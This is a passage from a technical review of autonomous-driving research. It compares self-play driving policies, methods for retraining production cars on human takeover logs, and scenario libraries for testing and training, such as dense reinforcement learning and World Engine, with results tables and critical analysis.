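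On the three CARLA route sets, the Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. Missed stop signs and red lights, wrong turns and blocked roads explain much of the gap. The transformer policy collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. Sometimes it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, and both cars braked and stayed stopped. Sisask and colleagues conclude that it relied too heavily on other drivers' cooperation, and that it still collides and leaves the road too often for real traffic. They propose larger networks, longer training, explicit rewards for following traffic rules, and simulated sensor errors and hidden road users.

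### Do random weights widen the population enough?

Defenders of self-play can reply that BehaviorBench tested the wrong version of it. Its self-play policies had fixed reward weights and encountered only drivers with the same priorities, while Gigaflow's encountered drivers with varied priorities. Distelzweig and colleagues themselves credit Gigaflow's random weights with narrowing the gap, though the approach requires enormous training runs and creates a new design problem, how to choose the ranges for the weights.

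The reply has a sound core. Suppose a share $w$ of the distance in a varied population $P$ involves encounters like those with human drivers. The overall incident rate must then be at least $w$ times the rate in those encounters, so

$$\lambda(\pi, H) \le \frac{\lambda(\pi, P)}{w}$$

If a policy drove 3 million km between incidents in such a population, and 1% of that distance involved human-like encounters, it would drive at least 30,000 km between incidents among humans. The formula gives no lower bound if there are no human-like encounters. Gigaflow's 3 million km can't be used in it directly, because every driver in that test had the same cautious weights.

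There is good evidence that random weights change behaviour. Sisask and colleagues found that pairs of cars with collision weights below a tenth of the maximum made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Other weights had less effect than their ranges suggest. Drivers avoided the edge of the road equally well whenever the penalty for leaving it was above a quarter of the maximum, so the top three quarters of that range added no variety in this respect.

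Evidence that the variety carries over to unfamiliar traffic is more mixed. Gigaflow's 0.43% collision rate in Waymax is lower than the 1.4% that Distelzweig and colleagues' fixed-weight policy caused among IDM cars in random scenes from the same dataset. But Gigaflow trained for about 30 times as much simulated time, and the simulators differ. The Tartu transformer also had random weights but far less training, and it collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes, so random weights are evidently not enough. They vary how heavily each driver is penalized for a crash or a harsh turn, but every driver still uses the same network, and the odd rule about who gives way in Tartu arose in a population with random weights.

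Later systems therefore add drivers that differ in other ways. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) fills real city maps with rule-based cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks and jaywalkers alongside the learning drivers. Its policy ranked first on nuPlan and on InterPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and ways of moving. On a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, the full SHRED system scored 0.631, Gigaflow 0.619, and a version of SHRED without those differences 0.604. Recorded human driving scores 0.722 and traffic that never moves scores about 0.50, so all three are still some way below human driving.

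Training a car among copies of itself may matter less than training it in varied traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car in the same simulator, which mixes several kinds of traffic. Self-play brought no consistent advantage across six tests, even with twice as many training updates.

Another option is to use human driving data in self-play training. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, and rewards the policy for driving as a model trained on human data would. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add only a small amount of human driving. Unlike Gigaflow, these methods need human data, but they target $H$ directly.

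### From boxes to cameras

A real car has to find the other road users before it can react to them. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, extended self-play to policies that work from images, in three stages:

1. A small "teacher" policy learns by self-play in the manner of Gigaflow, with exact positions as input, for 25 billion steps.
2. A larger "student" policy drives all the cars in a simulator called Gigapixel, which renders the view from each car as plain coloured boxes and strips. The teacher corrects the students as in DAgger, but for every car on the street at once.
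3. The researchers freeze the part of the student that plans and retrain the part that processes images, using pairs of real photographs and matching box drawings.

The teacher is necessary because RL from images is slow. In a test with a smaller network, learning from the teacher reached a given score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than RL from images. *Pictura* (2026) also applies self-play to the view from the car.

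Rowe and colleagues tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets in photographic detail. It scored 38.5, while the same network trained to copy human driving scored 35.7. In an ablation with a simpler version of the network, students trained among copies of themselves scored 33.2 and students trained alone among recorded traffic scored 30.1, so self-play itself helped.

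In the hardest HUGSIM scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, the order reversed, with self-play scoring 21.6 and imitation 32.5. The imitation policy tended to drive fast and outran its attackers, while the self-play policy gave way and got stuck. When they crashed, the self-play policy was moving at an average of 1.95 metres per second and the imitation policy at 5.27. A benchmark that rewards progress can therefore give a higher score to a policy that crashes at higher speed.

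The move to cameras also reintroduced recorded data. The training scenes start from 335,000 clips of real traffic, and pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded motion. The box world has no debris, bad weather or glare. The teacher has information about road users that the student's camera can't see, so it may brake for a child behind a van when the student's image shows no reason to brake.

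## Retraining production cars on their drivers' takeovers, 2025 to 2026

A carmaker with cars on the road collects records of human driving every day, including logs of the moments when drivers took over. Ren and colleagues used 11,162 of these moments to retrain the network in supervised production cars in three Chinese cities. HACO's policy learned while a supervisor sat at the wheel, whereas a network trained on logs learns afterwards, from drivers who were trying to get somewhere rather than teach it. These drivers often took over too late and sometimes for no good reason, and the logs don't show which takeovers had these problems.

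### Sixty seconds around a takeover

At each takeover, the car automatically saves the sensor data, the network's planned paths and the driver's actions from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after. Ren and colleagues removed faulty recordings, which left 11,162 segments, or about 186 hours of driving and four million frames. In one segment, the car missed a right turn. In others, it left too little room for a sanitation worker who had stepped into its path, turned right at night towards an oncoming vehicle, or headed for the kerb on a sharply curved ramp.

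Imitation learning needs a target for every frame, which is the path the network should have planned for the next six seconds. The usual target is the path the car took. For a frame two seconds before a takeover, that path is two seconds of the network's own driving, which the driver presumably disliked, followed by four seconds of the driver's correction. A network that copies it learns to continue the mistake for two seconds, or 20 metres at 10 metres per second, and then correct it.

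### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues look for a better target among many candidate paths. Five candidates come from the driver. Each is the recorded motion from a point 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds later, moved back to start at the car's present position. In the example above, a two-second shift starts the correction immediately. The log continues well beyond the takeover, so it also includes the motion needed for the last seconds of the shifted path.

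The method rejects a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its heading differs by more than 30 degrees, and substitutes a random variation of the recorded path. A shifted path with the right shape can still be in the wrong place. For example, a right turn that begins two seconds early may end on the pavement. In two of the paper's four illustrated scenes, the night-time turn and the ramp, some shifted paths leave the road.

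The other candidates are the deployed network's 32 plans for the frame and three random variations of each, stretched or compressed lengthwise and sideways. Including the recorded path, there are 134 candidates. The network's plans are especially useful after a needless takeover, because the original plan may have been the best.

### Learning to score a path

A second network, the scorer, gives each candidate a number that depends on the scene. Its training minimizes the sum of two losses.

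The first loss rewards agreement with the recording. In each frame, the candidate closest to the recorded path counts as the right answer, and the loss raises its score relative to the others. The recorded path is excluded from the candidates because choosing it would be trivial. This loss has full weight during ordinary driving and after a takeover, when the human is driving, but a tenth of that weight in the six seconds before a takeover.

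The second loss applies only to those six seconds, and it lowers the score of the recorded path $\tau^*$ relative to the 133 alternatives $\tau_i$:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s(\tau^*) - \tilde{s}}\right), \qquad \tilde{s} = \log\left(\frac{1}{133}\sum_{i=1}^{133} e^{\,s(\tau_i)}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the score and $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average in which high scores count most. The loss is 2.13 if the recorded path scores 2 points above this average, 0.69 if it scores the same and 0.13 if it scores 2 points below.

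This loss does not mark any one alternative as correct, because the car drove none of them and the log doesn't show how they would have turned out. Ren and colleagues also tried a scorer trained on pairs in which the recorded path was the preferred one, and the network retrained with it did worse, with a success rate of 76.31% against 81.39%.

The second loss also treats every takeover alike, marking down the recorded path whether or not the driver was right to step in. No later step separates justified takeovers from needless ones. There is some indirect protection against needless takeovers, because the scorer was also trained on a great deal of uninterrupted driving and may recognise the network's plan as normal.

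To check the scorer, Ren and colleagues had it choose paths for 15,202 frames of expert driving without takeovers. Its choices were on average 1.56 metres from the expert's path, compared with 5.0 metres for random choices and 0.33 metres for the available candidates closest to that path. The scorer is therefore far better than chance but still imprecise. The check also provides little evidence of how well it performs in the seconds before a takeover, when it is actually used, because nobody knows the right path there.

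### Replacing a third of the targets

The top-scoring candidate replaces the recorded path only if it scores more than 0.1 higher and the frame falls within the six seconds before a takeover. In a sample of training batches, this rule changed 34% of the targets in that window. A version without either restriction changed 78% and had a success rate two points lower.

The last step is plain imitation learning on the revised targets. It adjusts only the parts of the network that generate and rank paths, leaving the parts that interpret the sensors unchanged. The car does not run the scorer, so the update needs no extra computing power on board.

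### Results in 587 rebuilt scenes

Ren and colleagues tested the network in scenes rebuilt from other takeover logs. They used 4D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that can be rendered from new viewpoints. The simulator can therefore generate what the car's cameras and lidar would pick up wherever the network steers. A run succeeds if it passes automated checks, which include whether the planned paths are valid and whether the car avoids hitting road users, obstacles and kerbs. The comparison covers 587 scenes in which the hardware ran properly.

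| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed network | Copying the drivers | Direct optimisation against the scorer | Revised targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 88.16% | 92.65% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 76.72% | 77.25% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 73.68% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 36.73% | 51.02% |
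| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 70.21% | 72.34% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 77.34% | 81.60% |

The method reduced the number of failed scenes by 37%, from 171 to 108. The car improved most on left turns across oncoming traffic, where it got through 34 scenes instead of 20. The retrained car still failed in almost half of the scenes where it had to pass an obstacle.

The gain over the deployed network is too large to be explained by the choice of test scenes. The lead over the other retraining methods is less certain, because Ren and colleagues compared different settings of their own method on the same benchmark. When they shifted the driver's correction by only half a second, success was 75.25%, no better than copying. With shifts of up to 1.5 seconds it was 75.93%, and with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds it rose to 81.48%. Using five random variations of each plan instead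 of three lowered it to 78.62%. These are large differences for small changes, and the published version is the best of them, so part of its lead may come from settings that happened to suit these scenes.

### Why copying the drivers helped less

Copying the drivers' corrections helped overall, so they are worth learning from even in raw form. But it made the car slightly worse at handling cut-ins, with five more failed scenes than before. When a driver waits to see whether the system will react to a cut-in, the recorded correction comes later than the car should respond.

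In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian entered the car's path, and the deployed network braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. The retrained network began braking earlier and reached 3.8 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 10 metres per second stops in 20 metres at the lower rate and 13 metres at the higher one. Braking a second sooner would save another 10 metres, compared with the 7 metres saved by braking harder.

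Needless takeovers cause a different problem. Suppose the car is about to pass a parked van with plenty of room, and a nervous driver takes over and stops. Copying the driver then trains the car to stop behind parked vans. Ren and colleagues' method can keep the network's original plan if the scorer rates it higher.

### Why optimising against the scorer fell short

Ren and colleagues froze the trained scorer and adjusted the network directly so that its plans scored higher, without using candidates. This method beat copying by two points but trailed the revised targets by four.

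Their explanation is that the scorer was trained to score paths like those of the deployed network. As training changes the network, its plans may differ more from the paths in the scorer's training data, making the scores less reliable. They did not measure this drift, but Goodhart's law would predict it for a learned score as much as for a hand-written reward. With revised targets, the scorer chooses once from a fixed list. A scoring error can still select a poor path, but training can't push the network toward new paths that exploit the error.

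### DRARL: no cause, no training

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sort takeovers drawn from 2,843 disengagements during robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their method searches each recording for a cause, defined as behaviour by another road user that was rare in the driving policy's training.

A prediction network learns from the policy's training history how other road users tend to move. For each road user in the recording, it generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the road user's actual position has a probability below 0.01% under these predictions, the behaviour counts as unfamiliar. The method identifies the cause of the takeover as the part of the recording from the first unfamiliar moment until the driver takes over. If no road user's behaviour was unfamiliar, the method treats the takeover as having no cause and discards it.

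When a takeover has a cause, the policy trains in a simulation of the scene. In some attempts, the road user who caused the trouble repeats the recorded behaviour and only then starts reacting to the car. In others, that road user departs from the recording just before the unfamiliar behaviour and usually does something ordinary, which stops the policy from learning that every cyclist is about to dash into the road. *DTCCL* (2025), a design for autonomous buses, also makes many examples out of one takeover. It generates good and bad examples by altering the surrounding traffic, and reports planning performance 48.6% better than after direct retraining.

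Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of scene in the CARLA simulator, with 100 cases of each, and trained on about 5% of them:

| Training | Rushing cyclist or pedestrian: collided | Passed | Overtaking car cuts in: collided | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay of the log | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Random starting point for the cause | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

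In the remaining cases, including 39% of the crossings for the policy with random starting points, the car got stuck. The policy hardly improved when the researchers set the cause at the moment of the takeover. This supports the idea that the mistake worth correcting comes before the takeover, although an earlier starting point was not always better.

The evidence for the filter is weaker. It recognised 92.5% of 2,400 causeless cases, but these were frames of normal driving used in place of real needless takeovers. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,843 real disengagements the filter would discard. Their definition also counts only other road users as causes. If a car missed its turn in ordinary traffic, DRARL would find no cause and discard the case, even though the car had made a real mistake. Navigation problems made up the largest group of takeovers in the Chinese production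 cars.

### TakeAD: the expert's action over the policy's

Another way to avoid relying on unreliable drivers is to have a program take over. In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a camera-based policy drives in CARLA while PDM-Lite, the rule-based planner that scored higher than CaRL, monitors it using exact data on the traffic. PDM-Lite takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount.

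The policy first copies these corrections, mixed with its original training data. It then learns from preferences, with the expert's action at each moment of a takeover preferred over the policy's own most probable action. Training raises the probability of the expert's action relative to the rejected one, and stops once the expert's action is the most probable. HACO also learned a value estimate that ranked the human's action above the policy's, but TakeAD needs no such estimate.

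On Bench2Drive, a CARLA test with 220 difficult routes, the driving score rose from 61.82 to 71.39. The share of routes that the car completed in time and without a violation rose from 25.35% to 40.83%. A single round of training had raised that share to 29.82% with copying alone, 33.18% with preferences alone and 34.88% with both. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying makes the right action more likely but does too little to suppress the wrong one.

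Liu and colleagues repeated the cycle of takeovers and training five times. The first round produced 8,596 samples of takeover data and the second 6,106. The next three each produced between about 5,800 and 6,400, although the driving score kept rising until the fourth round. The researchers do not say whether each round covered the same distance. If it did, the takeover rate stopped falling while the driving was still improving, perhaps because a car that gets further along its route encounters more difficult situations.

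### TakeVLA: practice in the rebuilt scene

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, use the same expert for a method called TakeVLA. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, which writes a short sentence about what it should do and then plans a path that depends on the sentence. The expert takes over for 2.5 seconds in any of these cases:

- The expert would slow down behind another vehicle, and the policy has failed to do so for half a second.
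- A collision is less than a second away at present speeds.
- The car is stuck in dense traffic and has missed its chance to change lanes.

Like human drivers, a collision trigger this late produces late corrections. The log contains no correct path for the second before the takeover, so Gao and colleagues add a correct sentence instead, such as an instruction to stop at once. The policy has already learned to match its path to its sentences, so an earlier warning should lead to earlier braking. Unlike the method of Ren and colleagues, TakeVLA does not move the driver's path back in time.

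The policy then practises by RL in two-second reconstructions of the takeover scenes. It tries eight outputs for each scene, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average. Every fifth of a second, the reward is

$$r_\tau = -\lVert x_\tau - x_\tau^* \rVert - 30\,c_\tau$$

where $x_\tau$ is the car's position, $x_\tau^*$ is the expert's, and $c_\tau$ is 1 if the car overlaps another road user and 0 otherwise. The highest possible return is zero, for following the expert's path exactly. Staying parked is no refuge, since the distance grows as the expert drives off.

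The crash penalty is low by the standards of the 2021 audit. If the expert pulls away at 5 metres per second, a car that stays where it is loses about 27 points with the discount factor of 0.9. A car that keeps very close to the expert but hits something in the last two steps scores better, losing about 22. This matters less here than it would for a policy still learning to drive, because this one can already drive and an extra term keeps it close to the policy it started from.

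After three rounds, the Bench2Drive driving score had risen from 84.79 to 89.72 and the success rate from 64.84% to 73.73%. The average time to collision with road users ahead was 12% longer. The expert's takeovers alone accounted for about half of the first round's gain in driving score. The earlier warnings and the RL added more to the safety margin. When Gao and colleagues removed the collision penalty, the average time to collision fell from 8.16 to 7.54 seconds but the success rate stayed at 68.81%, which shows that a car can lose some of its safety margin without failing more routes.

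The third trigger deals with cars that stay put after a stop, a milder form of HACO's parked car. Policies trained by imitation tend to do this, and both TakeAD and the model underlying TakeVLA rely on a fixed rule to press the accelerator after a long wait. Without that rule, TakeVLA ran out of time on 9.22% of routes, compared with 12.39% before retraining.

PDM-Lite takes over by fixed rules, so nervousness, fatigue and distraction don't affect its takeovers. TakeAD and TakeVLA therefore show what a policy can learn from consistent takeovers, but not how well either method would work with ordinary drivers' logs.

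### What a pass in simulation leaves open

The test by Ren and colleagues uses log replay, so other vehicles repeat their recorded motion, part of which was a response to the human driver's correction. If the retrained car brakes two seconds earlier, a vehicle behind may hit it, even though a real driver would have slowed down. Log replay can also make the car look safer than it is, when a real driver would have done something dangerous that the recording doesn't contain. These effects can be large. In BehaviorBench, the same policy caused collisions about five times as often under log replay as among reactive cars.

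*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the logs also seldom show how a dangerous event would have developed. A simulated run without the driver therefore has to generate that part.

Every test scene also comes from a takeover, so the results can't show whether retraining introduced new mistakes in uneventful driving, which is most of what the car does.

The deployed network passed 71% of the scenes, although a person had taken over in all of them. Some of those takeovers were probably unnecessary. Others may have concerned comfort or the route, and none of the checks that Ren and colleagues list would fail a car for missing its turn. The 587 scenes are a selection of challenging ones, so the 71% does not apply to takeovers in general. It does show that even in difficult scenes, people who take over are often not preventing a crash.

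The retrained car could therefore become safer without its takeover rate falling. In simulation, it failed in 37% fewer scenes. But drivers might still take over in nearly all 587 scenes if they step in whenever the situation looks alarming, not only when the car is about to hit something.

Ren and colleagues do not report takeover or crash rates on the road after retraining. A fleet of this size could quickly measure any change in takeovers. If the old software led to 100 takeovers over some distance and the new software to 63 over the same distance, the difference would be almost three times its standard error, and this fleet has already logged more than a hundred times that many takeovers. The company would have to assign the two versions to cars at random so that roads and drivers were comparable. Comparing crash rates would take far longer because crashes are much rarer.

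### Takeover rates from the road

*World Engine* (2026) reports that a Huawei system drove about 200 km on real roads in Shanghai without a disengagement after post-training, while the earlier version had one. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

After the first month of its second-generation driving system, the Chinese carmaker XPENG announced in May 2026 that takeovers per 100 km across its customers' cars had fallen by 25.87% from the previous month, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG's Second-Gen VLA Smart Driving Mileage Share Exceeds 50% in First Month*. That is equivalent to driving 35% further between takeovers. When XPENG presented the system in March, it claimed a 60% reduction in safety-related takeovers, as Internet Info Agency (2026) reported.

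XPENG introduced a new driving model, so its figures don't show whether retraining on takeovers works. Drivers also changed how they used the system, and the number of trips that relied on it entirely rose by 27.84%. People who trust a system more may take over less often even if it drives no better, and a month-on-month comparison can't separate increased trust from better driving.

Tesla does not publish its takeover data, so outsiders depend on logs that volunteers submit. In 2025, Electrek used 40,000 miles of these logs to report that the then-latest version of Tesla's driver-assistance software averaged 342 miles between critical disengagements. Earlier releases in the same series had averaged more than 500 miles.

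## Dense reinforcement learning and World Engine: building scenario libraries

Ren and colleagues could retrain their network on 11,162 takeovers because drivers had encountered that many situations they disliked. A danger that arises once in ten million kilometres may appear in such logs once or never. Scenario libraries are meant to supply these rare cases.

Builders of a scenario library for testing must track how common each scenario is, so that the results can be used to estimate how often the car would crash on real roads. A training library only has to improve the policy, so it can include a larger share of dangerous scenarios than real roads do. Too large a share may still do harm, because a policy trained mostly on emergencies can learn to drive as if one were always about to happen.

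### Frequency times difficulty

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, describe each scenario with a few numbers. A cut-in needs two: the gap between the vehicles when the other one changes lanes, and the difference in their speeds. The library keeps the scenarios with the highest *criticality*:

$$V(x) = P(S \mid x)\,P(x)$$

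$P(x)$ is the probability of meeting scenario $x$ on the road, estimated from recordings of ordinary traffic. $P(S \mid x)$ is the probability of a crash in that scenario. Nobody knows this in advance for the car under test, so the method estimates it with a surrogate, a simulated driver fitted to human driving. Feng and colleagues would have preferred data from automated cars, but very little was public.

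Suppose one kind of cut-in occurs once in a million encounters and the surrogate crashes in a tenth of those cut-ins. Its criticality is $10^{-7}$. Another kind occurs once in a billion encounters and the surrogate always crashes, so its criticality is $10^{-9}$. The first kind's criticality is a hundred times higher, although it is easier to survive. Feng and colleagues give the example of a meteor hitting the car, which is extremely dangerous but useless as a test. Earlier methods that looked only for the worst case tended to overvalue such scenarios.

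Critical scenarios are hard to find because most scenarios have a criticality of zero, which gives a search no direction. The method therefore searches first with a simpler function that combines time to collision with distance from commonly observed traffic. It starts from many points, then spreads from each critical scenario to its neighbours. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, applied it to cut-ins, motorway exits and following another car. In all three cases it needed several orders of magnitude fewer tests than road testing to reach the same accuracy.

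### Weighting danger back to the road

A test that draws mostly dangerous scenarios produces far more crashes than the road would. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each crash a weight, the scenario's probability on the road divided by its probability in the test:

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I_i$$

Here $q$ is the probability with which the test draws a scenario, and $I_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is tight, and a car crashes in 2% of tight cut-ins and never in ordinary ones. Its true crash rate is 2 per million cut-ins. The developers run 2,000 tests, half of them tight:

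| | Tight cut-in | Ordinary cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the road | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of one crash | 0.0002 | about 2 |
| Tests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crashes | 20 | 0 |

The car crashed in 1% of the tests. Weighting each crash by 0.0002 gives the correct estimate of $20 \times 0.0002 / 2{,}000$, or 2 crashes per million cut-ins. In ordinary traffic, the developers would have needed ten million cut-ins to see 20 crashes.

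The large differences between the weights are also a weakness. Suppose the car has a second fault, which makes it crash in one ordinary cut-in per million. The true crash rate is now 3 per million, but a thousand ordinary tests have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the fault. If none of them does, the estimate stays near 2 per million. If one does, that single crash, with a weight of 2, raises the estimate to about 1,000 per million. The method is statistically unbiased because its estimates would average 3 per million over many repetitions, but almost every team that used it would get a figure that is too low.

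Feng and colleagues reserve a small share of tests for scenarios outside the library so that the estimate can include failures the surrogate did not have. They also prove that the random error disappears if the car's crash probability is the same multiple of the surrogate's in every scenario, though no real car meets that condition. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a follow-up, uses early test results to adapt the library to the car being tested.

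### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

Two numbers can describe a cut-in, but a busy motorway has far too many combinations to list. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, let simulated traffic drive naturally and changed only an occasional manoeuvre. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose when to interfere, through which vehicle, with what manoeuvre and with what probability.

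Ordinary RL does badly at this because nearly every step of a drive is uneventful and so provides little training signal. Wayve's car would have faced the same shortage as it improved. Dense RL makes a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second, and deletes from the training data the steps where that estimate shows no danger. It joins the remaining steps as if each had directly followed the last. The reward at the end of the drive then reaches the critical decisions without passing through hundreds of irrelevant ones.

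In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and earned 20 points whenever that car crashed. Each vehicle could choose among 33 actions every tenth of a second. Dense RL discarded 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. An otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

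Causing as many crashes as possible is the wrong goal for a test, however, since the result would depend on crashes that hardly ever happen on roads. Feng and colleagues derived a different reward from the variance of the crash estimate:

$$r(x) = -\,I(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q_\pi(x)}\,\frac{P(x)}{q_b(x)}$$

Here $q_\pi$ is the probability of drive $x$ in the learning traffic, and $q_b$ is its probability in the fixed traffic that generates the training drives. The penalty is largest for crashes that are fairly likely on the road but rare in the learning traffic. The ideal traffic under this reward produces crashes far more often than real traffic does, but keeps the different kinds of crash in their natural proportions.

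Keeping $q_b$ fixed mattered because, when the learning traffic generated its own training drives, crashes became much more frequent but the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate.

### The measured speed-up

The main simulation used a two-lane motorway and test drives of 400 metres. Feng and colleagues counted how many drives it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
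|---|---|---|
| Crashes per drive, before weighting | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Drives needed | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Distance driven | 76 million km | 36,400 km |

The trained traffic needed about 2,100 times fewer drives and, after weighting, gave the same crash rate. The speed-up was similar when a second driving system was tested in the same traffic without retraining. Across all their experiments, the researchers report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

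Crashes were 20,000 times more frequent in the trained traffic than in natural traffic, but the number of drives needed to reach the required precision fell only 2,100-fold. These figures imply that the estimate requires about 30 crashes in natural traffic and about 290 in the trained traffic. It requires more in the trained traffic because the crashes there have unequal weights, and a few with large weights make the estimate noisier.

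Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan. The car ran the open-source driving software Autoware and responded to virtual vehicles in a simulator synchronised with its movements. Michigan Engineering (2023) emphasises that this method saves money, because a car on a test track can meet many rare events in a short time.

### What the traffic model has to get right

The weights recover the crash rate in the simulated natural traffic. Feng and colleagues argue that this rate represents safety in the real world because the traffic model comes entirely from driving data. This assumes that the model matches real traffic, which testing inside the simulator cannot check. If the tight cut-ins in the earlier example occur three times in 10,000 in real traffic, every weight for them is a third of what it should be. The car's true crash rate is then 6 per million, but more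 simulated tests would only make the developers more confident in the estimate of 2 per million.

The frequencies of dangerous manoeuvres matter most, but they are the hardest to measure because recordings of ordinary traffic contain few of them. Drivers may also behave differently around a driverless car than around each other. The experiments with self-play policies showed how much a collision rate can change when only the surrounding traffic is different. According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the work dealt mainly with moving objects and road geometry and left weather as a possible extension.

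### World Engine: a library of the policy's own failures

*World Engine* builds a library for training. It selects scenes that the current policy handles badly, however common they are, and works in four steps:

1. **Find failures.** A policy trained by imitation plans a path for each recorded scene. A simple simulator moves the car along that path in log-replay traffic. If the car hits something or leaves the road, the scene goes into the library.
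2. **Rebuild the scene.** Gaussian splatting, the technique behind Ren and colleagues' test scenes, recreates the camera images from any position near the original route.
3. **Vary the traffic.** A diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into plausible motion, generates new behaviour for the other road users.
4. **Practise.** The policy trains by RL on the results, mixed with ordinary recorded driving.

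In the third step, the software can shift the destinations of nearby road users by up to a metre, which preserves the basic encounter but changes the details. It can instead give one of the three or so nearest road users a destination within a metre or two of the car's own, so that they compete for the same space. The diffusion model then computes how everyone would drive. The software rejects variants in which a vehicle leaves the road or a collision is unavoidable from the start.

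The public version of the experiment used nuPlan recordings. The policy failed in 5,340 of roughly 52,000 training scenes, or about one in ten. The researchers call these rare or long-tail events, but many are just scenes that were hard for this policy. Choosing them makes sense for training, which helps most where the policy is weak. A crash rate measured on such a library would be meaningless without the weights that a testing library provides.

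### How World Engine rewards the policy

The reward multiplies two safety factors by an average of three softer scores:

$$r = r_{\text{col}}\; r_{\text{road}}\;\frac{5\,r_{\text{progress}} + 5\,r_{\text{ttc}} + 2\,r_{\text{comfort}}}{12}$$

The collision factor $r_{\text{col}}$ is 1 if the car has no at-fault collision, 0.5 if it hits one stationary object and 0 if it hits a moving road user. The road factor is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. Progress is scored from 0 to 1 relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. The time-to-collision score is 1 if no collision would occur within a second at present speeds, and the comfort score is 1 if acceleration and steering stay within limits.

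By this formula, a car that stands still in a safe place scores 7/12, or 0.58. A car that hits a parked vehicle scores at most 0.5, and one that hits a pedestrian scores 0. Unlike most of the rewards in the 2021 audit, this one ranks standing still above crashing. However, a car can still get more than half the maximum score without moving. A penalty for departing from the original policy, similar to the one in RIFT, discourages this.

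### Results on 288 hard scenes

The test set contained 288 scenes chosen because baseline policies were likely to fail in them. A run succeeded if the car got through four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The overall score also included progress and safety margins.

| Post-training data | Success | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Common recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
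| Recordings of hard scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of hard scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Interactive hard scenes, traffic not varied | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full World Engine | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full method cut failures by more than half. On a test set of scenes that defeat a baseline, a different policy may do better simply because it has different weaknesses. That can't explain this gain, because post-training on common recordings also changed the policy, and its success rate fell.

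Success rates should be read alongside a measure of progress, because a four-second test counts a car that brakes and waits as a success. In the table, the policy trained on synthetic replays nearly matched the full method's success rate but made 30% less progress than the original policy. Varying the traffic in interactive scenes raised success by 11 points but lowered progress by 9 points. The full method still made slightly more progress than the original policy, so its higher success rate did not come from driving less far overall.

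Post-training a policy that had learned from about 50,000 scenes gave better results than imitation training on twice as many. The researchers estimate that imitation alone would need about ten times as much data to match the result in interactive tests, but they extrapolated this figure from a trend, well beyond the largest training set they tried.

### World Engine on a production system

Huawei's driving system is a harder test because it already performed well. The researchers trained a base policy on more than 80,000 hours of driving from over 100 cities, then post-trained it on a million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. Huawei's simulator fed artificial sensor data to the production car's computer over about 3,000 km of eventful driving.

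| Type of test | Scenarios | Change after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | 15.8% fewer collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, 24.1% fewer at junctions |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | 45.5% fewer collisions |
| Common driving | 10,986 | 13.2% fewer collisions with moving objects, 20.0% fewer with stationary ones |

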